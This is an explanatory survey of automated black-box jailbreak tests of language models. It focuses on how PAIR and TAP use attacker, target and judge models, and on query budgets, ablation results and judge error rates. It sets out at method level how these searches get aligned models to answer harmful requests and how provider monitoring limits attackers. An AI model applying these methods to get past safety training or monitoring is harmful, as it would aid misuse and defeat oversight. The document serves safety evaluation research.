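# Tree-search jailbreak tests of aligned language models: success rates, query budgets and transfer

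## What a black-box jailbreak test measures

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Since 2023, researchers have automated the search for jailbreaks by having one language model write candidate prompts for another, and they use the results as a safety test. If the search quickly finds working prompts for most of a list of harmful requests, the tested model's training is easy to get around. The best-known searches of this kind are PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which improves prompts along separate chains, and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which arranges them in a tree. Both need only black-box access, meaning the tester can send prompts and read responses but cannot look inside the model.

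A black-box jailbreak test measures how often an attack succeeds and how many attempts it makes. People quote the success rate, but it means little without the number of attempts. A model that complies with 90% of requests after thirty attempts each is easier to jailbreak than one that does so after thirty thousand.

### Safety training and its limits

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. They then fine-tune it on human preferences, or on feedback from another AI system, to make preferred responses more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the usual result as a refusal mechanism, through which the model identifies harmful requests and declines them. Researchers call a model with this training "aligned". The word has a much wider meaning elsewhere, but Zou, Wang and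 colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out that the jailbreak literature uses it only for the aim of not generating harmful content.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) provides the definition of a jailbreak attack that later work uses. The attacker takes a prompt that asks for something the model has learned to avoid and submits a modified version, trying to get an on-topic response to the original. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attribute the weakness to two features of training. Safety can conflict with the model's other objectives, such as following instructions. Safety training also covers a narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

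Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the models behind ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which left them brittle when a prompt obscured the user's intent. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has instead trained for safe output, which can mean a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. Such answers complicate testing because they are neither refusals nor obviously successful jailbreaks.

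### What the tester can see

Wei and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as someone who works through a chat interface, sees neither the weights (the numbers that training sets) nor the training data, and may not change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or edit earlier messages. Outside testers often have only this kind of access, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their main commercial models. It is also realistic, because a malicious customer would have the same access. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), who introduced TAP in *Tree of Attacks*, add that a successful black-box attack shows that keeping a model's details secret does not protect it.

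Black-box scores are harder to interpret because many providers put filters around the model that check its inputs and outputs. From the outside, a refusal written by the model can look identical to one substituted by a filter. The score therefore measures the whole deployed system, and a tester who wants to measure the safety training alone must find a way to switch the filters off.

### Target, attacker and judge

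An automated test has three roles. The target is the model under test. The attacker is the model that writes candidate prompts. The judge, which may be a model or a simple rule, reads the original request and the target's response and decides whether the response counts as a success.

Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate the judge's task with a mild request that Wei and colleagues had used earlier, asking how to cut down a stop sign. In this example, the attacker has written a prompt to elicit instructions and the target has answered.

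- If the answer contains relevant instructions for cutting down the sign, the jailbreak has succeeded.
- If the target apologises and declines, it has failed.
- If the target explains how to make a stop sign, it has also failed, although the target refused nothing.

Off-topic answers are hard to classify. An attacker that keeps rewording a request can drift away from it, and a prompt about repairing a fallen stop sign will get a friendly answer that is useless to the attacker. A judge that only checked for the absence of an apology would record a success. Wei and colleagues put such answers in a separate class, "unclear". They did not grade on-topic answers for quality or accuracy because they were studying whether the model stopped refusing, so an answer they counted as a success might not help a criminal.

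When the judge rejects a response, the attacker receives the failed prompt, the response and the score, and writes another prompt. The target doesn't see the earlier attempts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR as sending each candidate prompt to the target in a new conversation. These tests therefore don't cover attacks in which a person coaxes a chatbot step by step over a long conversation.

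Testers can use any models as the attacker, target and judge. For their main experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, which they call the evaluator. The evaluator also screens prompts before the target sees them. A different attacker or judge could have given the same target a different score, so a success rate is incomplete without the names of all three models.

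### The lists of requests

A test also needs a list of harmful requests, and three lists recur in this literature. The PAIR researchers chose the AdvBench subset, which has 50 requests for harmful information in 32 categories, from AdvBench, a larger collection by Zou and colleagues. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories of misuse based on OpenAI's usage policies. HarmBench's standard text set has 200 self-contained requests on subjects that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment.

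The lists overlap, because JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests on AdvBench and the same competition. Agreement between results on two of the lists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. JailbreakBench also says that many earlier collections contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. It checked its own list for both faults, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to catch models that score well by refusing everything.

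The number of requests also matters. On a list of 50, each request accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. If the 50 were a random sample of harmful requests, an observed success rate of 90% would be compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. With 200 requests, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. The 50 are not a random sample, which makes the uncertainty greater. Small differences between methods on the AdvBench subset therefore deserve little weight.

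The harms that the lists leave out are harder to quantify. HarmBench has 510 requests, some of which come with a specific document or image so that the benchmark includes harms a search engine could not easily supply. The 200 standard requests have no such attachments. A high success rate on them shows that the target stopped refusing, but it shows much less about how far the answers would help someone who already has a search engine.

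### Success rate, queries and transfer

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the search found at least one working prompt. If a tester tries ten requests and finds a working prompt for seven of them, the rate is 70%, however many prompts failed before each success. Mazeika and colleagues instead define it as the share of test prompts that work. The two definitions agree when a method submits a single final prompt for each request, but differ when a method has many tries and only the best one counts, as is normal in a tree search.

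A query is one prompt sent to the target for one response. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran eleven attacks on the HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests, counts every independently generated response as a query, even when several come back in one batch. The attacker's work of writing prompts is counted separately because it doesn't involve querying the target.

Transfer means that a prompt found on one model also works on another. It lets a tester search on a model that is easy to query many times, then try only the finished prompts on the model of interest. A low transfer rate is weak evidence of safety, because prompts found on another model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do by searching against the target directly.

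### Searching over tokens instead of prompts

PAIR and TAP produce readable text. When they appeared, the main alternative was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), developed by Zou and colleagues. GCG appends a string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to the request and improves the string in rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to estimate how every possible one-token change would affect the model's output, tests a batch of promising changes on the model, and keeps the best. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so GCG cannot run directly against a model behind a commercial interface. The strings it finds usually make no sense to people, and a filter that looks for improbable text can catch them.

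Chao, Robey and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds with a batch of 512, or about 256,000 queries per request, and capped PAIR at 90 queries. The difference is real, but these figures slightly overstate the advantage of prompt-level search. The 256,000 queries are a budget fixed in advance, and GCG runs them on the tester's own copy of a model, where no provider counts them. Against a closed model, the attacker needs to send only the finished string. Zou and colleagues did this with strings tuned on small open models, and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

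Published figures disagree on whether access to a model's weights makes an attack stronger. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with unusually firm refusals, Mehrotra and colleagues report success rates on the AdvBench subset of 54% for GCG, which uses the weights, and 4% for TAP, which does not. The 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, which uses the JailbreakBench requests and a different judge, reports success rates on the same model of 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR, another black-box attack. Either table alone could mislead a reader, but a low black-box score does not rule out a much higher one for an attacker who has the weights.

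### Tree of Thoughts

The tree in TAP resembles the one in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier technique for ordinary problem solving. A language model works through a problem in intermediate steps, or "thoughts", while keeping several lines of reasoning open. One test problem was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several opening moves, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. It then rates each position by how likely it is to lead to 24; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the ratings as "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The model drops the hopeless positions and expands the rest. From 6, 9 and 13, the move 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 6 and 4, whose product is 24.

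Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but call Tree of Thoughts "not directly applicable" to their problem, because writing a jailbreak does not break down into individual steps. In the Game of 24, a position halfway down the tree is a partial solution, and each move brings the end nearer. Every position in TAP is already a complete prompt, and the prompts below it are rewrites of it, so going deeper does not necessarily bring the search closer to a working jailbreak. Both methods branch out and then discard the weaker branches, but because of this difference, the results for Tree of Thoughts on puzzles are not evidence that a tree helps in a jailbreak search, which has to be tested in experiments with jailbreaks.

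### Why attempts matter to a defender

He and colleagues argue that the resources a black-box attack uses should be measured in queries to the target. Every such attack has to make queries, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them. Total computation is harder to measure because outsiders do not know how much a closed model uses.

Some of the restrictions hardly limit a search. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page gives misuse as one reason for capping traffic, but the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's newest public model. Although new customers may start with a lower limit, a search that needs thirty queries per harmful request would still use little of it.

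Account monitoring is the more serious obstacle. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models describe automated scanning, human review of suspicious projects, 55-day storage of prompts and outputs, and penalties up to permanent account closure. Anthropic bases its warnings on the amount of violating behaviour across a customer's account. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation and does not separate out jailbreak attempts.

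Under this sort of monitoring, each failed attempt carries some risk for the attacker, so a model that is jailbroken on the fortieth try is safer in practice than one that is jailbroken on the second. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) extends this idea by measuring the strength of a model's safeguards as the estimated dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, including the price of each query.

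It is difficult to say how much safer, because the providers do not publish how many violating prompts trigger a warning, and enforcement probably varies by subject. OpenAI currently names only suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for blocking an individual user, while the request lists cover many more subjects. There is therefore no way yet to convert an average of thirty queries per request into a probability of getting caught.

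## How the tree search works and what each part adds

PAIR and TAP use the same loop of attacker, target and judge. PAIR runs many short copies of this loop in parallel, while TAP runs one larger search that branches each prompt into several new ones and discards the weakest. TAP's developers tested its parts by removing them one at a time in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Branching had the larger effect on the success rate, while discarding off-topic prompts had the larger effect on the number of queries.

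### PAIR: many short chains

A PAIR chain begins with an attacker that knows the request and has an empty history. As Chao and colleagues set it out, each round has four steps:

1. The attacker proposes a prompt, along with a short note on how it improves on the last one.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge scores the answer. In the original experiments the scores run from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak.
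4. If the answer falls short, the prompt, answer and score go into the history, and the attacker refines its prompt in the next round.

The chain ends at the first jailbreak or after a fixed number of rounds. The attacker's weights never change, so any improvement within a chain comes from the growing record of failed attempts.

A single chain often fails, so Chao and colleagues run many at once. For each request, PAIR can send at most the number of chains times the number of rounds in each. The first version of the paper used 20 chains of three rounds, for a maximum of 60 queries, and the 2024 revision uses 30 chains of three rounds, for a maximum of 90. PAIR sends the maximum only when every chain fails.

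Readers comparing PAIR results need to know which of these limits applies. Mehrotra and colleagues seem to have used the smaller limit when they compared PAIR with TAP, since PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2-7B, where it failed on all 50 requests.

### Depth against breadth in PAIR

A budget of 90 queries also allows nine chains of ten rounds, or 90 unrelated prompts. To choose between depth and breadth, Chao and colleagues ran chains of one to eight rounds against GPT-3.5 on thirty tasks. Jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second query, and each further round added less. Performance got worse in chains of more than 50 rounds, apparently because the attacker kept repeating itself. The 2024 revision reports the same pattern with Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target. PAIR therefore limits its chains to three rounds.

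*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR from three rounds to 15 against Llama-2-7B. The twelve extra rounds produced two more jailbreaks, 11% of PAIR's total. The paper's own method, which also uses a numerical signal of how close the target is to complying, made 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. The paper attributes the difference to PAIR's lack of such a signal. Flat refusals look much alike, so they show that an attempt failed but not whether it came close.

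Easy requests succeed early and leave the experiment, so only hard ones remain for the later rounds. Diminishing returns therefore do not prove that refinement is useless. A fair test would compare a second round of refinement with a second attempt from scratch, which Chao and colleagues did not do.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on misuse monitors, compared refining a prompt over several rounds with repeating the first round. Its attacker had up to ten rounds on each of 100 requests, and the researchers ran it 20 times per request. To succeed, a prompt had to get past a monitor and also draw a harmful answer from the model. If 4 of the 20 runs succeeded in the first round, for example, repeating that round three times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 4/20)³, or about 49%. The researchers calculated this figure for every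 request and compared the total with the refining attacker's results. Repeating the first round did better for every number of rounds above one. Refinement did better only when the attacker could also see successes and failures from other runs, and then by a negligible margin.

Results on weaker targets point the other way. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran single PAIR chains on 100 HarmBench requests, using three versions of the attacker's instructions. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 20% after one round to 40% after two and 59% after three. In their data, three separate first prompts, one from each version of the instructions, together broke 48% of the requests, while one chain of three rounds, also three queries per request, broke 59% on average. Against the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B,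 the two approaches were about equal, at 66% and 67%.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the papers tested different target models. A weakly trained model often gives partial answers, which the attacker can use to decide what to change. A well-defended model mostly refuses, so starting over with a new prompt works as well as refining the old one. This would fit the explanation in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, although none of these papers tests it directly. If this explanation is right, results from small open models overstate how much refinement helps against the models most people use.

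### Two faults that TAP tries to correct

Mehrotra and colleagues designed TAP to address two faults they saw in PAIR. One was redundancy. Every chain starts from the same instructions and an empty history, so many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies.

The other fault was drift, in which the attacker's prompts stop asking for what the original request asked for. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the attacker's prompts had drifted. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* also reports that after a few refusals, the attacker tends to avoid another by asking for something else. PAIR still sends these prompts to the target, which wastes queries because they cannot produce a jailbreak.

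TAP deals with redundancy by branching and with drift by checking prompts before sending them. With branching, the attacker starts from the same empty history only a few times. After that, each branch has its own record of attempts, and the branches can pursue different strategies.

### One round of TAP

TAP has three settings. The branching factor is the number of new prompts written from each existing one, the width is the largest number of prompts kept at the end of a round, and the depth is the maximum number of rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues used a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. The search starts from the original request, and each round goes as follows:

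1. For every prompt still in the tree, the attacker writes four new versions, using the history of that branch.
2. The evaluator compares each new prompt with the original request and discards any that ask for something different. The target never sees these.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator, now acting as judge, scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
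4. If more than ten prompts remain, TAP keeps the ten with the highest scores. It breaks ties arbitrarily.

The second and fourth steps both prune the tree. The second step, the off-topic check, happens before the target is queried, so it saves queries directly. The fourth step, the ranking, happens after the target has answered, so it saves no queries in the current round but determines where the next round's queries go.

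PAIR is a special case of this procedure, with a branching factor of 1 and no off-topic check. The attacker writes one new prompt per round, so the tree becomes a chain. Mehrotra and colleagues say that both kinds of pruning must be off for the two methods to match, while *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of safety testing, mentions only the off-topic check. The two descriptions agree in practice, because a chain has only one current prompt and the ranking step has nothing to remove.

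However, the equivalence holds only for one chain, and PAIR's standard setup runs many. A published comparison compares one TAP tree of up to ten rounds with 20 or 30 PAIR chains of three rounds. The methods then differ in the number of fresh starts, the depth and the maximum number of queries, as well as in branching and pruning, so we cannot tell from their scores which of these differences caused the gap.

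### The query ceiling

The settings limit the number of queries TAP can send for one request. TAP reaches this limit when the search never succeeds and the evaluator never finds a prompt off-topic.

| Round | Prompts at the start | Most queries in the round | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 to 10 | 10 | 40 each | 340 |

The first round turns the original request into four prompts. TAP keeps all four because the width is ten, and they produce 16 in the second round. It keeps ten of those, which produce 40 in the third. Every later round also starts with ten prompts and uses 40 queries, so ten rounds use at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries.

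Mehrotra and colleagues give the limit as 400 queries, the product of the three settings. This is simpler than the calculation that gives 340, but it assumes every round begins with ten prompts, so it overcounts by 36 queries in the first round and 24 in the second. Their paper also gives a more exact sum, which comes to 380 because it covers eleven rounds instead of ten. All three numbers are valid upper limits for a ten-round search, and 340 is the tightest.

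The ranking step keeps the limit this low. Without it, a branching factor of 4 would allow more than a million queries in the tenth round and about 1.4 million in total. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) states the general rule that a search grows in proportion to its depth if it keeps a fixed number of candidates per layer, and otherwise can grow exponentially. TAP's off-topic check usually removes many candidates, but it doesn't guarantee a lower limit because it keeps every candidate that meets its standard, and all of them might.

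In tests, TAP averaged far fewer than 340 queries per request. On GPT-4 Turbo, it averaged 22.5, including requests on which it failed. Most of those searches succeeded, and a search that succeeds in the first two rounds uses at most 20 queries.

Early success cannot fully explain the low average, because the average was also low where TAP nearly always failed. On Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on only 2 of the 50 requests and averaged 66.4 queries. The 48 failures therefore used at most 69 queries each on average, about a fifth of the ceiling. Either the evaluator discarded most of the prompts as off-topic, or many searches ran out of usable prompts before the tenth round.

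The query count also excludes the work done by the attacker and evaluator models. The attacker has to write a prompt and the evaluator has to read it before the off-topic check can discard it. The check therefore saves queries to the target but not calls to the attacker. This suits someone whose main worry is detection by the target's provider, but TAP's total computation falls by less than its query count.

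### Removing branching and pruning

To find out what each part of TAP contributes, Mehrotra and colleagues ran two reduced versions on the AdvBench subset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. One version had no off-topic check but still kept the ten best prompts. The other had no branching. Because a single chain sends few queries, they ran this second version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. The table also includes their result for PAIR on the same target and requests.

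| Method | Branching factor | Off-topic check | Requests broken, of 50 | Success rate | Mean queries per request |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full TAP | 4 | Yes | 42 | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 4 | No | 36 | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching, 40 runs | 1 | Yes | 24 | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 1 | No | 22 | 44% | 47.1 |

The version without the off-topic check had a success rate of 72%, according to both the paper's table and the poster that Mehrotra and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly says that this version had the higher success rate.

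Branching is associated with a large gain in success rate, from 48% to 84% with the off-topic check and from PAIR's 44% to 72% without it. The check adds less, 4 percentage points for chains and 12 for the tree, but it is associated with fewer queries in both cases. It cuts the tree's average number of queries by more than half.

Part of that reduction in queries comes from the higher success rate. Failed searches use the most queries, and full TAP had 8 of them, compared with 14 without the check. The two columns of results are therefore not independent measures of what pruning does.

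### Why pruning can raise success

Discarding some prompts before they reach the target helps the search find more jailbreaks because the tree keeps only ten prompts each round. If the tree had unlimited room, a version that sent every prompt to the target would find everything that a more selective version finds.

Mehrotra and colleagues point out that off-topic prompts can take all ten places. Suppose a round produces 40 prompts, 25 of which have drifted to some harmless subject. The target answers those 25 helpfully and refuses the other 15. If the judge scores a helpful but irrelevant answer even slightly higher than a refusal, off-topic prompts get the ten highest scores, and the ranking step deletes every on-topic prompt. An off-topic check before the query prevents this by removing the 25 before they can be ranked.

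Off-topic prompts also harm later rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues found that an off-topic prompt made the attacker's next prompt up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too. A tree filled with irrelevant prompts therefore tends to produce more of them, which wastes the remaining queries.

This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment offers only modest support for it. With the off-topic check, TAP succeeded on six more of the 50 requests. If the 50 were a random sample, the 95% range for the success rate would be about 71% to 92% for full TAP and 58% to 83% without the check. These ranges overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The evidence that branching helps is stronger, because the range without branching is about 35% to 61%, entirely below the range for full TAP.

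### What the ablation leaves open

The experiment used one attacker and 50 requests against one target, GPT-4 Turbo. Mehrotra and colleagues chose it because it was the most advanced commercial model when they ran the tests. TAP also did well on GPT-4 Turbo, and the result might have been different on Llama-2-7B, where TAP did poorly.

None of the tested versions of TAP removed the ranking step. TAP needs some limit on the number of prompts to run to depth ten, but a version that kept ten prompts at random would have been easy to test, and would have shown whether ranking by the judge's scores guides the search or only limits its size. The scores may often be little help. When the target refuses every prompt outright, all the answers deserve the same low score, so TAP chooses among the prompts by arbitrary tie-breaking. The same happens if the judge only answers yes or no, a variant that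 Mehrotra and colleagues also tried.

Removing branching also removed most of the search's depth, so the fall in success rate from 84% to 48% reflects both changes. The version without branching averaged 33.1 queries over 50 requests, or about 1,655 in total. Even if all of these went to the 26 requests on which it failed, each would have received about 64 queries, spread over 40 runs. Those runs therefore sent fewer than two queries each on average, although the depth setting allowed ten. The likely cause is the off-topic check, because a chain without branching has only one current prompt, and if the evaluator discards it, nothing remains to send.

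The version without the off-topic check reportedly averaged 55.4 queries per request, fewer than the published settings imply. It failed on 14 of the 50 requests, and with nothing to remove prompts before the query, each failure should have used the full 340 queries. Those failures alone would put the average above 95. Some searches must have ended early or produced fewer than four usable prompts per branch, perhaps because the attacker's output was in the wrong format. The published settings therefore do not fully determine how many queries TAP sends, and a tester who repeats the experiment may need a different number of queries.

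The ablation's main weakness is that the versions did not spend the same number of queries on hard requests. PAIR stopped after 60, while the version without the off-topic check may have spent close to 200 on each of its failures. Average query counts over all requests do not show this difference. A method that sends more prompts will succeed on more requests, even if the extra prompts are no better. The branching versions did find more jailbreaks, but the ablation does not show how much of that gain came from the tree and how much from the extra queries.

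Later work offers some indirect support for both branching and pruning. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses a tree of conversations to train an attacker that works over several turns. In separate tests on three open models, removing the tree lowered the success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, and the paper calls pruning crucial on all three. The tree there generates training material for the attacker, whereas TAP's attacker learns nothing from one request to the next. The results therefore make it more credible that branching and pruning are useful in general, but they are little evidence of how much the two add to TAP.

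### How much the later rounds add

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on depth in TAP. Franco ran a smaller version of TAP against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, among other models. The tests used 7,826 requests, a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. By the same arithmetic as before, the three rounds use at most 3, 9 and 12 queries, or 24 in total.

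About half of the successes came in the first round (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals differ from the paper's final counts of confirmed jailbreaks, 393 and 685, so the proportions are more useful than the raw counts.

The attacker writes its first-round prompts before it has seen any answer from the target, so neither refinement nor ranking can have contributed to first-round successes. Those successes took at most 3 of the 24 available queries. On these models, a search that stopped after three prompts would therefore have found about half of what TAP found.

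The remaining requests needed more queries, but not necessarily a tree search. As with PAIR, the later rounds included only requests that had failed in earlier rounds, which could explain their lower yield per query even if refinement helped. Their successes may also have come from the extra queries alone, since Franco did not run a version that spent all 24 queries on fresh first-round prompts. That kind of repetition beat refinement in the DeepMind experiment.

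## How success is judged

A success rate is only as accurate as the judge. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it accepts as jailbreaks, and its false-negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks it rejects.

### One judge with two jobs

The judge that steers and stops a TAP search can also produce the final score. Mehrotra and colleagues took their main results from the GPT-4 judge that ran the search, so a request counted as broken if GPT-4 had stopped the search. PAIR works the same way. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on longer attacks, points out that an unreliable judge in this role affects both the attack and the reported result.

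The judge's false negatives and false positives don't cancel out, because the search continues after a false negative and may still find a jailbreak that the judge accepts. A false positive ends the search, so nothing later corrects it.

Even a judge that rarely errs can produce many false successes when an attack sends many queries. Suppose a target never complies, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its responses, with independent errors. The chance of at least one false success in n queries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 26% for 30 queries, about 60% for 90 (the most that the 2024 version of PAIR sends) and 97% for the 340 that a TAP search can use. With 90 or 340 queries, this perfectly safe model would therefore seem to fail on most requests.

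In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) sampled 12 million responses from a small open model and found that the error rate of one judge, Granite, varied from prompt to prompt. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost every jailbreak Granite reported was a false positive, and these false positives made up about 1.4% of the responses.

When the judge's errors cluster on certain requests, fewer requests can produce a false success. If all the errors fell on one request in ten, with a 10% error rate there, the average error rate would still be 1%, but at most 10% of requests could produce a false success. But a search runs longest on the hardest requests, so the judge has the most chances to make a mistake on them.

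The search can also move towards responses that the judge scores too highly. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes this risk for an attacker that trains on a judge's scores, where each round can amplify a bias in the judge. TAP involves no training, but it keeps the highest-scoring prompts and rewrites them, so it probably has a milder form of this problem.

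### PAIR's test of six judges

For the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human experts. They collected 100 prompts and responses for AdvBench requests and used the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
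| Rule from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, although GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often. They chose it because they considered false positives the worse error and because an open judge lets other researchers reproduce the results. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was higher than BERT's and the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, although they describe it as the lowest.

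The percentages in the table all fit a sample of 57 harmless responses and 43 jailbreaks. If that was the sample, Llama Guard wrongly labelled 4 of the harmless responses as jailbreaks and GPT-4 wrongly labelled 9. Llama Guard was chosen for this lower false positive rate, but the difference is uncertain because the 95% ranges overlap, at about 3% to 17% for Llama Guard and 8% to 27% for GPT-4. It is much clearer that Llama Guard misses more jailbreaks, since it missed 20 of the 43 and GPT-4 missed 3.

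Error rates of 7% and 16% are far above the 1% in the illustration, but they don't apply to every response in a search. A judge rarely mistakes a flat refusal for a jailbreak. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test of PAIR on Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 judged none of the 3,000 responses to be jailbreaks, so its false-positive rate on them was probably below 0.1%. False positives are a greater risk with targets that give long, cautious or partial answers.

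Other tests have ranked these judges differently. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human ratings of five target models and found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge had a much lower false-positive rate. *LatentBreak* (2025) found GPT-4 more prone to false positives than the HarmBench classifier, and less consistent. The tests used different responses and instructions, so a judge's error rate in one may not hold in another.

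### Human scores for TAP and PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 0% for their GPT-4 judge. To check whether these errors had distorted their results, they also scored the responses themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The table lists five of their nine targets.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4 judge | TAP, human | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, human |
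|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 70% | 86% | 62% |

TAP's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 90% to 74% while PAIR's stayed at 60%, so TAP's lead shrank from 30 percentage points to 14. Across all nine targets, TAP's average fell from 78% to 66% and PAIR's from 58% to 53%. TAP still beat PAIR on every target, so its ranking above PAIR is more credible than the size of its lead.

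The human scores are inconsistent with a false-negative rate of zero for the judge, GPT-4. On GPT-4 Turbo, the humans counted 29 successes for PAIR and the judge counted 22, so the judge must have rejected at least seven responses that the humans accepted. They may have applied different standards. The judge counted a response as a success only if it gave the top score, which was reserved for detailed and complete answers, while the humans followed the guidelines of Wei and colleagues, under which quality doesn't matter.

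### Replacing the judge

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP with three other judges in control of the search, and used GPT-4 to score the results each time. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Judge during the search | Off-topic check | Success rate, scored by GPT-4 | Mean queries per request |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 4% | 4.4 |
| Search for refusal phrases | No | 4% | 5.6 |
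| Llama Guard | No | 26% | 78.7 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the success rate fell from 84% to 4% for the same target and attacker. GPT-3.5 repeatedly misclassified harmless responses as jailbreaks, and each error ended a search. TAP can send four queries in its first round, so an average of 4.4 queries per search means that most searches stopped almost immediately.

If GPT-3.5 had also produced the final scores, the same experiment would probably have shown a success rate near 100% in fewer than five queries, the best result in the paper. A low query count can therefore result from a weak target or a weak judge, and readers need scores from a second judge or from people to tell which.

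With Llama Guard as the judge, TAP used more queries than with GPT-4 and found fewer jailbreaks, as one would expect from a judge that misses many of them. Part of the difference comes from the lack of an off-topic check in the Llama Guard run, but TAP without that check still reached a 72% success rate with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama Guard also had to judge each response without seeing the prompt.

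Changing the scoring scale had almost no effect. When GPT-4 answered only yes or no, TAP had a success rate of 86% and averaged 23.4 queries. This suggests that the judge helps more by stopping the search at the right time than by ranking failed attempts.

### A separate judge for the final score

An obvious remedy is to use one judge to guide the search and another to score the results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested a simple version of this without an attacker model. They sent 100 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama-2-13B and sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. One version of the test used the same classifier to select the best of the 49 responses and to decide whether it was a jailbreak, while the other used a separate classifier to select the response.

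Using one classifier both to select a response and to judge it can't give a lower success rate, because the classifier selects a passing response whenever there is one. Using a separate classifier reduced the rate only modestly. However, the two classifiers were trained in the same way on the same kind of data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

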